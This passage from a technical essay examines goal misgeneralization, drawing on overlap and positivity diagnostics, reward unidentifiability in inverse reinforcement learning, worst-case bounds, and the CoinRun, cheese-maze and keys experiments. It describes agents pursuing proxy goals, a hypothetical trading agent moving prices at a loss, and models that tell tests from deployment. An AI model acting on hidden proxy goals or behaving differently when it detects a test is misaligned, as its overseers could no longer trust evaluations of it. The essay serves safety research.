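A classifier can find a dependence like this one without anyone guessing which features are involved. Statisticians use the propensity score, the probability that a person receives the treatment given their other characteristics. A score of 0 or 1 means that some group received only one treatment. For training data, the equivalent is the probability that the intended feature is present given all the features on which a rival goal might depend. A developer can estimate it by training a classifier to predict the intended feature from the others and testing it on held-out data. If the predictions are almost perfect, the intended feature hardly ever varies separately from the rest.

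In the coding example, the visible tests passed in 6,903 attempts, and 6,900 of these repaired the fault, so their score is 0.9996. The 3,097 attempts that failed the tests have a score of 0. A histogram of the scores would have a bar at each end and nothing in between. The rule "repaired if the tests pass" is right in 99.97% of attempts.

D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017), in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates*, make the connection exact. They define strict overlap, which requires the propensity score e(x) to stay a fixed distance η away from both ends:

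η ≤ e(x) ≤ 1 − η, for some η between 0 and 0.5.

Ordinary overlap is enough to identify an effect, but many modern estimators need strict overlap to give reliable results. If strict overlap holds, no classifier can predict the variable with accuracy above 1 − η. Even the best classifier, which guesses the more common value in each group, is wrong whenever the rarer value occurs, and that happens with probability at least η.

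A related inequality tells a developer how much of the data has any useful variation. If a classifier is right with probability c, then

share of situations with a score between η and 1 − η ≤ (1 − c)/η.

With c = 0.9997 and η = 0.1, the share is at most 0.3%, so at least 99.7% of the company's training attempts lie in groups where one value of the intended feature outnumbers the other by more than nine to one.

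A classifier can predict the intended feature accurately for two reasons, and the developer should find out which one applies. If the feature is present in 99.9% of situations, it rarely varies, and a classifier that always predicts it will be right 99.9% of the time. If the feature is present in about half of the situations and a classifier still predicts it almost perfectly, it varies only together with something else. Low accuracy does not establish overlap, because the classifier may be too weak to find the pattern, or the situations where the feature does not vary may be too few to affect the average much.

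Propensity scores can also mislead after an analyst has turned them into weights. In *The Relative Performance of Targeted Maximum Likelihood Estimators*, Porter (2011) describes how this happens as the rare cases in a group dwindle. While a few remain, each receives a huge weight, and the analyst can see that something is wrong. Once none remain, no huge weights appear, and the variance of the estimate may fall while its bias rises rapidly.

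### Searching for groups and testing the estimator

A propensity score shows that some situations lack variation, but a regression tree can also describe those situations in words. A tree splits the data on one feature at a time into groups with different treatment rates, and a user can then look for groups that are large enough to matter and have a rate near 0 or 1. In training data, such a group might be "tasks in Python with fewer than fifty lines", and a developer would then know where to look for the cause. Ring and Schomaker note that PoRT, the existing algorithm of this kind, has so far handled only two-valued treatments and that its user must decide what counts as a violation. A search over many groups will find some extreme rates by chance, so someone who knows how the data were produced still needs to explain each suspicious group.

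For continuous features, such as the distance between a coin and the end of a level, an empty cell means little. Ring and Schomaker's diagnostic measures how much data lies near each prediction that an analysis requires. The user has to decide what counts as near and how much data is enough. A developer could similarly count the training situations that resemble each expected deployment situation.

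None of these checks measures how much damage a gap does to a particular conclusion. Petersen, Porter and colleagues (2010), in *Diagnosing and Responding to Violations in the Positivity Assumption*, present a procedure for this, the parametric bootstrap:

1. Fit a model of the whole process that generated the data: the patients' characteristics, the treatment they receive, and the outcome. The fitted model implies an exact treatment effect.
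2. Draw many artificial datasets from the model, each as large as the original.
3. Apply the chosen estimator to each dataset, average the results, and subtract the exact effect. The difference is an estimate of the bias.

Porter suggests treating the result as a "red flag" if the bias is at least as large as the standard error, or if correcting for it would change the conclusion. One example is a rare HIV mutation, present in about 1% of 401 cases in which patients started a new drug regimen. One estimate of the mutation's effect on the logarithm of the viral load was 2.85, with a standard error of 0.14, which looks like overwhelming evidence. But the bootstrap estimate of the bias was −0.37. When Porter recalculated the standard error by resampling the original data, it was 2.77, which meant the analysis contained almost no information about the mutation.

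The bootstrap can reveal bias, but a small bootstrap estimate does not rule it out. In one of Porter's simulations, it detected 78% of the true bias of a weighted estimate. In another, where the treatment had a correlation of 0.95 with a confounding variable, it detected only about a third for most of the estimators. Much of this weakness comes from step 1, where the fitted model fills any empty cell by extrapolation. The procedure then treats the extrapolated effect as the truth. Ring and Schomaker add that the bootstrap tests one estimator at a time and does not show whether the fault lies in that estimator or in the data.

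The closest equivalent for training data is an experiment with a planted goal. The developer chooses a goal, computes its rewards on situations drawn from the training distribution, trains a small agent on them, and observes the agent in situations where the goal and its rival diverge. The developer then repeats this with the rival as the rewarded goal. If the violation is structural, the two sets of rewards are identical, so the developer doesn't need to train anything. If it is a near-violation, the experiment shows whether the few situations that distinguish the goals are enough to change how a small agent behaves, though a larger agent could behave differently.

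### Many features, texts and images

Analysts often add covariates to make exchangeability more plausible. D'Amour and colleagues show that this makes overlap harder to achieve, because each new covariate gives a classifier another clue about the treatment. For strict overlap to hold with a fixed η, all the clues together must stay weak, so the average clue must become weaker as their number grows.

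Their main theorem limits how far the averages of the covariates can differ between treated and untreated people. Suppose half the population receives the treatment, η is 0.1, and the p covariates are independent and take the values 0 or 1. The theorem then implies

average difference in frequency ≤ 1.33/√p.

With 100 covariates, overlap requires the treated and untreated groups to differ by at most 13 percentage points on average. With 10,000, the limit is 1.3 points. These limits apply to the population itself, so a larger sample does not relax them. If a training situation has 10,000 independent features, then situations with and without the intended feature must be almost the same on nearly all of them. Randomizing the intended feature achieves this automatically, but data collected in any other way are unlikely to meet the requirement.

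The limit is looser if the covariates are highly correlated, as neighbouring pixels in an image are. D'Amour and colleagues also describe cases in which the treatment depends only on a short summary of the covariates, such as a few of them or a hidden category. Strict overlap for the summary then guarantees strict overlap for the full set. A further assumption is needed that the summary is enough to secure exchangeability.

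*Text and Causal Inference* (2020), a review of methods that use text to adjust for confounding, lists what this result implies for text as an open problem. In one respect, text is worse than a long list of covariates. Suppose the intended feature is whether an answer is truthful, and a developer trains a classifier to predict it from the full answer. The answer contains the statement being judged, so a good enough classifier will succeed even if truthfulness varies freely across lengths, tones and subjects. The same happens with an image of a level in which the coin is visible. *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations* (2022) calls such violations apparent because they result from adjusting for the whole text. It proposes learning a representation that keeps enough information to deal with confounding but discards enough to restore overlap.

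*Text Rationalization for Robust Causal Effect Estimation* (2025) separates these cases from real gaps by defining an observational-level violation. This occurs when the propensity score estimated from the full text falls outside the range from ε to 1 − ε for some text, but the true score given only the features that matter always stays inside it. The effect is still identified, but its estimates become unstable.

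An auditor of texts or images must therefore extract the relevant features before running the classifier on them. Because these features are not labelled in advance, people or another model must label them, and labelling errors can create or hide gaps. If a model is more likely to label an answer as truthful when its tone is confident, the table will overstate how closely truthfulness and confidence vary together. Preference data have the same problem because the features behind a person's judgment are latent.

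Long sequences of decisions also multiply the combinations. To evaluate a treatment plan, an analyst needs patients whose doctors followed it at every step. Smit and colleagues cite a study in which reinforcement learning produced a plan for treating sepsis from the records of 3,855 patients, of whom only a few dozen effectively counted towards its evaluation. Even if doctors agree with a plan nine times out of ten, independently at each step, only 0.5% of patients will have followed it throughout after fifty steps, or about 20 out of 3,855. An agent that takes hundreds of actions per task will likewise produce few complete sequences that match any alternative way of acting.

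### Three reasons why variation is missing

In AI training, a combination may be absent by chance, by the developer's choice of tasks, or by necessity.

An overlap violation is random if it occurs by chance. For example, a generator might place coins at random but produce 500 levels without ever putting a coin behind an enemy. The developer can then generate more levels or deliberately create one with a coin behind an enemy.

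In CoinRun, the researchers chose to create the gap. More often, a gap results from a choice developers made for unrelated reasons, as when the coding company filtered its tasks. Filters deserve particular attention in an audit because they tend to remove unusual cases, including those where two features that usually match do not. The resulting gap is structural, but the developer can close it by changing the filter.

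Some variables stay constant out of necessity, because no change to the training process could make them vary. A model that finishes training in March has seen no situation from April, so the goals "follow the user's instructions" and "follow the user's instructions until April" would have earned the same reward throughout. A developer can write a later date into a training task, but this doesn't supply the news, prices and software versions that come with a real later date. Developers face a similar limit with decisions that have serious real consequences. They can let an agent make small real payments during training, but they cannot let it learn by causing blackouts on a working power grid. They have to use a simulation, and if anything reveals that it is one, then whether the consequences are real never varies in training for these decisions. This matters most for models that can recognise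 tests.

Ring and Schomaker argue that true structural violations are extremely rare in medicine once the research question makes sense, because somebody will occasionally give a treatment even to patients who shouldn't get it, such as penicillin to patients who are allergic to it. This argument depends on people being unreliable, but a level generator never puts a coin where its code doesn't allow one, and training data can't include tasks that take place after training ends. Auditors of training data should therefore expect structural violations much more often than medical statisticians do.

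### Features nobody listed

Every check described so far starts from a list of features, and the resulting table does not show which features the list left out. When Cody and colleagues left the autoencoder region out of their test on rotated digits, coverage no longer correlated with error, because the remaining features, such as loops and the amount of ink, hardly change when a digit is rotated. Even with the region included, the network recognised only 21% of the digits that had been rotated by 90 degrees and counted as fully covered.

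An auditor of CoinRun might list the enemies, pits and platforms but take the coin's fixed position for granted. The table would then show a lot of variation but leave out the coin's position. Features that never change are especially easy to overlook because nothing in the data draws attention to them, yet they are the ones the audit is meant to find.

A developer who has a sample of deployment inputs can train a classifier to distinguish them from training inputs, then examine which features it relies on. This may reveal a difference that nobody thought of, such as a coin in the middle of a level. The method cannot identify the rival goal for which the difference matters, and it does not help with situations that arise only after the developer collects the sample.

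## Which objectives an agent's behaviour leaves possible

An audit can show that two goals would have earned the same reward in training. An observer can also use the agent's behaviour as evidence, by asking which reward functions would explain all of it. But even if the observer knows the agent's policy in every training situation and exactly how the environment works, infinitely many reward functions usually fit, and some of them would make the agent act very differently after training.

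### Inverse reinforcement learning

Inverse reinforcement learning starts with a policy and searches for the reward functions that would explain it, reversing ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts with a reward function and searches for a policy that earns as much as possible. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) mentions its use in studying animals and in teaching machines by demonstration when a suitable reward is hard to write by hand.

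In this field, an environment consists of states, actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A reward t steps from now counts γᵗ times as much as the same reward now.

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell found the basic condition in 2000, and Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, build on it. Let R list the reward for each state, let P_a be the matrix of transition probabilities under action a, and let P_π be the same matrix under the observed policy. The policy is optimal for R if and only if, for every action a,

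(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0,

where I is the identity matrix. The product (I − γP_π)⁻¹R is the discounted reward that the agent can expect from each state if it keeps to its policy. Multiplying it by P_π − P_a compares the states to which the policy leads with those to which action a would lead. The condition therefore means that the agent could never gain by taking action a once and then returning to its policy.

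For example, suppose there are two states, 1 and 2, and two actions, "stay" and "switch". The agent switches from state 1 to state 2 and then stays there. The inequalities reduce to R(2) ≥ R(1), so the rewards (0, 1), (5, 6), (0, 1000) and (3, 3) are all compatible with its behaviour.

### Two kinds of unidentifiability

Amin and Singh separate two reasons why behaviour does not determine a reward function. One, which they call representational unidentifiability, is that adding the same constant to every reward, or multiplying every reward by the same positive number, does not change the agent's behaviour in any environment. Subtracting the smallest reward from all of them and dividing by the range removes this ambiguity. For example, (1, 2, 3, 4) becomes (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1). Amin and Singh prove that two reward functions lead to the same optimal policies in every environment exactly when they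 have the same standard form after this rescaling.

They also count a constant reward, such as (3, 3), as representational ambiguity. Every behaviour is optimal under a constant reward, so no observation can rule it out. In the two-state example, only representational ambiguity remains, so an observer who assumes that the agent prefers one state to the other can conclude that it prefers state 2.

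Experimental unidentifiability arises when no choice available in the environment would distinguish between two possible reward functions. Amin and Singh's example is a maze in which the agent always takes a shortest path to a square x. Perhaps only x is rewarding, or perhaps another square y carries a smaller reward, which the agent collects whenever y lies on a shortest path to x. Both explanations predict the same moves in this maze. If the walls were moved so that x was eleven steps away and y only four, and the agent went to y, the observer would learn that y is also rewarding.

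This resembles an overlap violation because observing the same maze for longer cannot help. The observer already knows the whole policy, and only a different maze would narrow the set of compatible rewards. The important difference is that the observer may know what the agent does on every square of the original maze, including x and y, so an auditor who checked each square would find no gap. The missing cases are choices in which the agent must give up some of one thing to get another.

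*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) describes a closer counterpart to the empty cell. If the agent cannot reach a transition (a particular step from one state to another), the reward for that transition can take any value without changing the agent's behaviour elsewhere. An optimal agent may also avoid states that it could reach, and the rewards in those states can vary almost freely as long as they do not make it worthwhile to go there. An agent that sometimes takes inferior actions eventually visits every reachable state and so reveals more about its preferences, just as doctors who prescribe penicillin by mistake supply data that careful doctors would not.

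### How many rewards explain one policy

One can calculate the size of the remaining set for agents that behave somewhat randomly. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that an agent maximizes its reward plus λ times the entropy of its choices, which is larger the more evenly it spreads them. Such an agent takes every action with positive probability. Rewards now depend on both the state and the action. From earlier work by Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, they take the formula

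r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) v(s′),

where T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from state s to s′, and the sum runs over all s′. The observer can choose any function v that assigns a number to each state. For each choice, the formula gives exactly one reward function for which the observed policy is optimal, and v(s) is then the value the agent expects from state s onwards. The set of compatible rewards thus has as many free parameters as there are states. One of these parameters only adds a constant to all rewards, but the others change what the agent wants.

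In the two-state example with γ = 0.5, raising v(1) by 1 changes the rewards as follows:

- staying in state 1 earns 0.5 more
- switching from state 1 to state 2 earns 1 more
- staying in state 2 earns the same as before
- switching from state 2 to state 1 earns 0.5 less.

These changes give the agent no reason to act differently. It gains 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + … = 1 by staying in state 1 forever, and it also gains 1 by leaving at once. But an agent with γ = 0.8 would gain 0.5/(1 − 0.8) = 2.5 by staying and only 1 by leaving, so an observer who saw a more patient agent with the same reward could detect the difference.

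### The rank condition for two environments

Rolland and colleagues turn this idea into a test. Suppose two agents maximize the same reward in environments with the same states and actions but possibly different transition probabilities or discount factors. The formula then gives two expressions for every r(s, a), one from each agent. Setting them equal gives one equation for each state-action pair, with the functions v₁ and v₂ as unknowns.

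To see whether the equations have enough information, write the matrix I − γ₁T₁ for an action next to the matrix I − γ₂T₂ for the same action, and stack the results for all actions. T₁ and T₂ are the action's transition matrices in the two environments. If |S| is the number of states, the observer can recover the reward up to an added constant if and only if

rank of the stacked matrix = 2|S| − 1.

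The rank is the number of independent rows. One of the 2|S| unknowns always stays undetermined because adding a constant to every reward does not affect behaviour.

With two states, the rank must be 3. The table gives the stacked matrix for two agents with the same discount factor and for two agents with different ones.

| Action and starting state | Both agents with γ = 0.5 | One with γ = 0.5, one with γ = 0.8 |
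|---|---|---|
| Stay, state 1 | 0.5, 0, 0.5, 0 | 0.5, 0, 0.2, 0 |
| Stay, state 2 | 0, 0.5, 0, 0.5 | 0, 0.5, 0, 0.2 |
| Switch, state 1 | 1, −0.5, 1, −0.5 | 1, −0.5, 1, −0.8 |
| Switch, state 2 | −0.5, 1, −0.5, 1 | −0.5, 1, −0.8, 1 |
| Rank | 2 | 3 |

In the middle column, both "switch" rows are linear combinations of the "stay" rows. For example, the third row is twice the first minus the second. The rank is therefore 2, and watching the same environment twice adds no information. In the right-hand column, the only linear relation is that the two "switch" rows have the same sum as the two "stay" rows. The rank is therefore 3, so the two agents together determine the reward up to a constant.

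Rolland and colleagues generated 100 random pairs of environments with 18 states and five actions, and every pair reached the required rank of 35. The rank condition also held for a grid of 100 squares when the two environments differed only in how often the agent's moves had random results.

Like overlap, the rank condition can hold even when the evidence is weak. Discount factors of 0.50 and 0.51 satisfy it in the two-state example, but the two agents would behave so similarly that small errors in the observed policies could hide the difference, as in a near-violation of overlap. Rolland and colleagues require a margin to allow for errors in the transition probabilities. If each estimated transition matrix may be wrong by ε, the second smallest singular value of the stacked matrix must exceed ε√(2|A|) times the larger discount factor, where |A| is the number of actions. This singular value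 measures how close the stacked matrix is to falling below the required rank.

The condition may be hard to apply to a trained network. The discount factor is set during training, so changing it means training another network, which may acquire a different goal. Changing the transition probabilities does not require retraining, but the theorem then assumes that the agent also acts optimally under the new probabilities. A network that performs well only in familiar environments would not meet this assumption.

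### Variables the agent cannot influence

An observer cannot identify some parts of a reward function, however many environments they try. Rolland and colleagues call a variable exogenous if its next value depends only on its present value, not on the agent's action or anything else. Their examples are the weather, customer demand and stock market movements. They prove that if the state includes a variable that is exogenous in every environment, no number of agents is enough to identify the reward.

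Let e be an exogenous variable, and add to the reward any term g(e) that depends on it alone. The total that the agent expects under policy π is then

E_π[Σ γᵗ (r(sₜ, aₜ) + g(eₜ))] = E_π[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)] + E[Σ γᵗ g(eₜ)],

where the sums run over all time steps t. The last term does not depend on π, because the agent's actions have no effect on e. It adds the same amount to the value of every policy, so the best policy stays the same whatever g is.

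The theorem does not cover an agent that gains influence over the variable after training, but we can infer what could happen from the same equation. Once actions affect e, the last term depends on the policy, so the agent has a reason to change e. Suppose a company trains a trading agent on recorded share prices. The recording does not react to the agent's orders, so an agent that wants only profit and one that wants both profit and a high share price will trade identically. In deployment, large orders move the market, and the second agent may buy shares at a loss to push up the price. Because g can be arbitrarily large without affecting behaviour in training, there is no limit to the loss it might accept.

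The audit described earlier could miss this problem. The recorded price may take many values, each occurring with every kind of portfolio, so a cross-tabulation would have no empty cells. But the data contain no case where the agent's action changed the price. Training cannot remove the extra term either, because both agents earn the same profit. This does not make such a term likely to arise, but neither the training rewards nor the agent's behaviour in training could rule it out.

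The observer may be able to predict behaviour without knowing the reward if the variable remains outside the agent's control. Rolland and colleagues prove that every reward compatible with two observed agents leads to an optimal policy in a third environment if and only if watching an agent there would reveal nothing further about the reward. They test this in a grid where the wind pushes the agent one square at a time. After four agents had faced different wind patterns, further agents added no information. The recovered reward differed from the true reward but still produced the right policy for a new wind pattern. In a model of a firm's investments, the rank was 552 instead of the required 799, yet the condition for prediction held in an environment where productivity fluctuated much more. The agents in these new environments had no more control over the wind or the productivity shocks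 than before.

### When the environment changes

The ambiguity usually does little harm to predictions in an unchanged environment. Skalse and Abate study three standard models of behaviour. The first agent always acts optimally, the second is "Boltzmann-rational" and takes better actions with higher probability, and the third maximizes reward plus entropy, as above. For the last two, which are noisy, all reward functions compatible with the agent's behaviour rank all policies in the same order. An optimal agent's behaviour shows which policies are best but, except in very simple environments, does not show how the others compare.

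These guarantees fail when the environment changes. Skalse and Abate prove for all three models that after any change in the transition probabilities, even in a single state, some compatible rewards are as far apart as their distance measure allows. The same is true after any change in the discount factor, unless the agent's actions don't affect where it goes.

A tiny change can matter so much because the hidden part of the reward has no size limit. In the two-state example, suppose the changes in the rewards are multiplied by 1,000. With γ = 0.5, staying in state 1 and leaving it still yield the same amount, 1,000. With γ = 0.51, staying yields 500/0.49 ≈ 1,020 and leaving yields 1,000. If the other rewards are around 1, this difference of 20 will dominate the agent's decision.

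Skalse and colleagues found a similar effect for rewards that depend on where an action leads. Suppose an action leads to either of two states with equal probability. Rewards of 1 and 1 for those states have the same average as rewards of 101 and −99, so both pairs produce the same behaviour. If the probabilities change to 60% and 40%, the first pair still averages 1, but the second averages 21.

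These results are consistent with the successful predictions in the windy grid. Rolland and colleagues observed several environments and assumed that rewards depend only on the state and the action, whereas Skalse and Abate consider one environment and allow the reward to depend on the resulting state as well. An observer's ability to predict an agent in a new environment thus depends on how many environments the observer has seen and which reward functions they exclude in advance. Skalse and colleagues conclude that if training and deployment have very different reachable states, there is no guarantee, and the learned reward depends mostly on the inductive bias of the method that inferred it.

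### Reward and rationality

All these results assume that the observer knows how the agent turns its reward into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann drop this assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017). They describe an agent by a reward function R and a "planner" p, which maps the reward to a policy and includes the agent's biases and mistakes. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the observed policy π if p(R) = π.

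Without restrictions on the planner, every reward function is compatible with every policy, because some planner always maps that reward function to that policy. An agent that runs past the coin to the end of a CoinRun level might be competently pursuing the goal of reaching the end, or it might have the goal of avoiding the end and always choose the worst action for that goal. If a planner p and a reward function R fit the behaviour, then so do −p and −R, where −p produces from any reward function the policy that p would produce from its negative.

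Preferring simpler explanations does not exclude the ones that seem contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of each pair of planner and reward by the length of the shortest program that describes it. The reversed pair needs only two extra minus signs, so it is about as complex as the original. Other odd explanations are even among the simplest. In one, the agent has a constant reward and follows its policy regardless. In another, the agent gets a reward of 1 for whatever action it takes, and its planner looks only one step ahead.

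Observing the agent in more environments can remove the experimental ambiguity that Amin and Singh describe, but it does not necessarily reveal the agent's objective. The observer also has to make assumptions about which rewards are plausible or what counts as roughly rational behaviour, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. People make such assumptions about each other all the time, and often agree on them.

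The argument depends on comparing complexity in a "reasonable" programming language, since one can design a language in which any chosen explanation is short. Armstrong and Mindermann also only conjecture that the explanation a person would endorse is more complex than the odd ones. Their reasons concern human biases, such as letting an irrelevant number influence how much one will pay, so they may apply less to a simple agent.

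A competent agent that wants to reach the end of each level will act identically to an agent that wants to avoid the end but always acts against its own goal. Someone who only needs to predict the agent can therefore ignore the ambiguity. It matters when extracting the agent's reward to give to another system, because the two explanations would produce opposite behaviour there.

It also matters to the definition of goal misgeneralization, which separates a wrong goal from a lack of capability. An agent that ignores a moved coin might have the goal of reaching the coin but fail to recognise it in a new place. Langosco and colleagues could point to the agent's skill at avoiding enemies and obstacles, which makes a general loss of ability implausible. But to conclude from this skill that the agent is pursuing another goal, they have to judge which mistakes a capable agent would make.

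### Whether a network has a reward function at all

A network might be a large collection of learned responses with no goal. This corresponds to the explanation with a constant reward and a fixed policy, which an observer cannot rule out from behaviour alone. Examining the network's internals might provide other evidence.

Under the entropy model, the claim that an agent maximizes some reward cannot be tested in a single environment. The formula by Cao and colleagues gives a suitable reward for any policy that assigns every action a positive probability, even if those probabilities were drawn at random. With two environments, the claim becomes testable because the same reward has to explain both policies.

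In the two-state example, the test uses the odds of staying, which are the probability of staying divided by the probability of switching. If two agents have the same reward and the same λ but different discount factors, the product of their odds in the two states must be the same, because the values of the future states cancel when one adds the logarithms of the odds. For example, if one agent has odds of 4 in state 1 and 1 in state 2, the other may have odds of 8 and 0.5. If the other had odds of 8 and 1, no common reward could explain both agents.

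Brown and Young's mazes provide evidence of this kind, since a single score per object predicted most of an agent's preferences between two objects. A network of unrelated responses would be unlikely to be this consistent. But the scores failed to predict the preference for about 10% of the held-out pairs, and scores for a few objects are much simpler than a reward for every situation.

Some preferences do not fit any reward function. Skalse and Abate cite earlier work that gives natural examples, and Rolland and colleagues acknowledge the problem but assume that their agents maximize a reward. Other researchers make weaker claims. Shah and colleagues define goals by behaviour alone, and Bellot and colleagues use a causal model to represent how an agent makes decisions, but do not say whether the agent contains one. Under these definitions, we can ask about the goals of any network, but should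 judge the answer by how well it predicts the network's behaviour.

### Worst-case bounds

Someone who has to decide whether to deploy an agent may care less about its reward function than about how often it will do the right thing. It is possible to put limits on this frequency without any assumption about goals. Suppose that 90% of the situations in deployment have counterparts in the tests, and that the agent succeeds in 95% of these. Nothing is known about the other 10%. The overall success rate is lowest if the agent fails in all the uncovered situations, and highest if it succeeds in all of them:

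lowest: 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0 = 85.5%

highest: 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 1 = 95.5%.

Statisticians often call such limits Manski bounds, after the economist Charles Manski. Bellot and colleagues credit Manski and James Robins with showing, around 1990, that data can provide useful bounds on a value without identifying it exactly. The range from 0.1 to 0.7 in the altered heart study comes from the same calculation.

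The width of the range always equals the uncovered share, here 10 percentage points, so further tests in covered situations cannot reduce it. Even a perfect record in those situations would guarantee an overall success rate of only 90%. In the uncovered situations alone, the success rate could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. The overall range can therefore look reassuringly narrow even though the tests do not show how the agent behaves in the cases where its goal might differ from the intended one.

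The calculation also assumes that the agent will succeed as often in the covered situations as it did in the tests. If the agent can tell a test from deployment, the tests do not cover deployment, and the bounds for every situation are 0% and 100%.

### Bounding an agent's choices

Bellot and colleagues derive tighter limits by assuming that the agent acts sensibly on its beliefs. Their bounds concern an agent that chooses among decisions d and receives a utility Y between 0 and 1. They make four assumptions:

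1. A causal model of the world, which may differ from the true one, can represent how the agent decides.
2. The agent is "grounded", meaning that its model correctly predicts what each decision leads to in the training environment.
3. It chooses the decision with the highest expected utility according to its model.
4. The observer knows the results of every decision in training. This is a form of overlap, which an agent can provide by trying each decision with positive probability in every situation before it settles on a policy.

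In deployment, something fixes one or more variables at the values z, and the agent sees the context c. Call the agent weakly predictable if the observer can rule out at least one decision. To state when this is possible, consider the training cases with decision d. Let q be the share of them in which both c and z occurred, m the average utility in those cases, and k the share in which the variables had values other than z. Then write

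L(d) = mq / (q + k)

U(d) = (mq + k) / (q + k).

L(d) and U(d) are the lowest and highest utilities that the agent could expect from d, given what the observer has seen. By the theorem, the observer can rule out a decision d* if and only if some other decision d has L(d) > U(d*). If the observer can't rule out any decision, then for any two decisions, the first is better under some causal models that fit all the data and the second is better under others.

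If the agent sees no context, both denominators equal 1, and the formulas become the worst-case bounds just described. The covered share is then q, the probability that the variables would have had the values z anyway.

The medical AI described earlier, which must treat patients on a second drug that fixes their blood pressure, shows how this works. Among the 40% of training patients who naturally had that blood pressure, the first treatment always worked, while the second worked in half of the cases. The bounds are therefore

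first treatment: from 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 to 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.0

second treatment: from 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 to 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8.

The ranges overlap, so the observer cannot rule out either treatment, even though the first was twice as successful among the patients with the right blood pressure. By the AI's estimate, the first treatment could be anywhere from 0.4 worse to 0.8 better than the second.

If the covered share of patients, those who naturally had the relevant blood pressure, were p, the observer could rule out the second treatment when p × 1 > p × 0.5 + (1 − p), which means p > 2/3. A smaller difference between the treatments would require a larger p. If the covered share is the same for both decisions, it must exceed one half even if one of them always works and the other never does.

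The bounds also depend on what the observer knows about the change. If the AI learns only that the causes of blood pressure have changed, the observer can't rule out any decision, whatever the AI did in training. Suppose instead that the AI moves to older patients, and both the AI and the observer know that 90% of them have high blood pressure, compared with 40% in training. The first treatment could then be up to 0.55 worse than the second by the AI's estimate, a slightly looser limit than when a drug holds blood pressure fixed. Bellot and colleagues also prove that observing an agent grounded in several environments can tighten the bounds, as can knowing which variables influence which others.

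The assumptions need not hold exactly. If the AI's beliefs about the training environment can be wrong by up to 0.1 in total variation distance (a standard measure of how much two distributions differ), the limit of 0.4 becomes 0.55. If the AI notices only differences in utility of at least a certain size, the observer can rule out a decision only when another is better by at least that much.

For goal misgeneralization, the most important assumption is that the observer knows the agent's utility. Bellot and colleagues relax it by letting the AI pursue a proxy for the measured health outcome. Suppose that when the outcome is good in training, the proxy is satisfied at least 90% of the time, whatever the treatment and blood pressure. The first treatment could then be up to 0.64 worse than the second, as measured by the proxy. The observer does not need to know how the proxy relates to the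 outcome in deployment, because the bounds allow for every possible relationship. But the 90% figure is a claim about the agent's goal, and the observer would have to justify it with something other than the behaviour it is supposed to explain.

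## How much variation reinforcement learning needs

Because many goals are consistent with the same behaviour, a developer would do better to prevent the ambiguity during training than to resolve it afterwards. The training distribution must therefore include situations where the intended goal and the proxy lead to different behaviour. In some experiments that varied the number of these situations, including them in 1 or 2% of levels was enough to change what the agent pursued, but in others the agent still pursued the proxy after encountering thousands of them.

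### Coins, cheese and keys

Langosco and colleagues tested how stable the CoinRun agent's preference for the end of the level was. They trained a series of agents that differed only in how many training levels had the coin in a random reachable place. They then ran each agent on levels where the coin was always placed at random, and counted how often it missed the coin and ran to the end.

With random coins in just 2% of the training levels, this failure became much rarer, and larger shares reduced it further. The standard training set had 100,000 levels, so 2% would be about 2,000. *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021) presented an earlier version of the experiment. In a comment on that post, adamShimi read the plot as showing that 2% cut the failures to a third. adamShimi also noticed that agents died or got stuck more often as the share of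 random coins rose, and suggested that perhaps these agents had learned that running right was not enough but were not yet competent to do anything more complicated.

An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it sometimes, so Langosco and colleagues calculated, as a baseline, how often an agent would touch the coin if it were invisible. Even the agents that had only seen coins at the end missed the coin less often than the baseline implies, so the coin may have attracted them slightly. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and found that such agents earned nearly the same reward whether the coin was visible or not.

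Shah and colleagues also tried varying how far the coin could be from the end of the level, instead of how often it moved. When they placed it at random within the last 20% of each training level, the agent later collected coins anywhere in the level. So it was enough to move the coin a long way in a few levels, or a short way in most of them.

Moving the goal short distances helped less in a maze. Langosco and colleagues trained a mouse to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner, and it later went to that corner wherever the cheese was. They then let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around the corner, and increased the region's size from 1 to 16. The mouse found randomly placed cheese more often as the region grew, but it kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. This surprised them somewhat, because the proxy was already imperfect in training.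 One possible reason is that a mouse heading for the corner ends up near the cheese anyway and loses only the time for a short detour, so each of these levels penalizes the proxy very little.

In the third game, the agent earns a reward only for opening chests, and each chest uses up one key. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, and the test levels had twice as many keys as chests. In the test, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in its own inventory, which the game displays in a corner of the screen. Collecting keys was a proxy that did not exactly match the reward even in training. Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent may have learned this proxy because it offers more frequent successes than opening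 chests.

### Two proxies in one agent

In CoinRun's original training levels, the coin was next to a wall at the right end, so "move to the coin", "move to the wall" and "move right" all led to the same place. Langosco and colleagues found that different parts of one agent had learned different proxies.

Langosco and colleagues used an actor-critic method, which trains an actor to choose actions and a critic to estimate how much reward is still to come. The critic's estimates guide the actor's training. To test the critic, they compared its estimates for 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a coin. The estimates were much higher near the end of the level, and the coin made no discernible difference.

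To test the actor, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. The critic's value estimate was highest just before the wall, so an actor that sought the situations with the highest estimates would have stopped at the wall or returned to it. Someone who had inspected only the critic would have predicted the wrong behaviour. The researchers add that an actor could pursue a proxy even if its critic had learned the true value of every situation.

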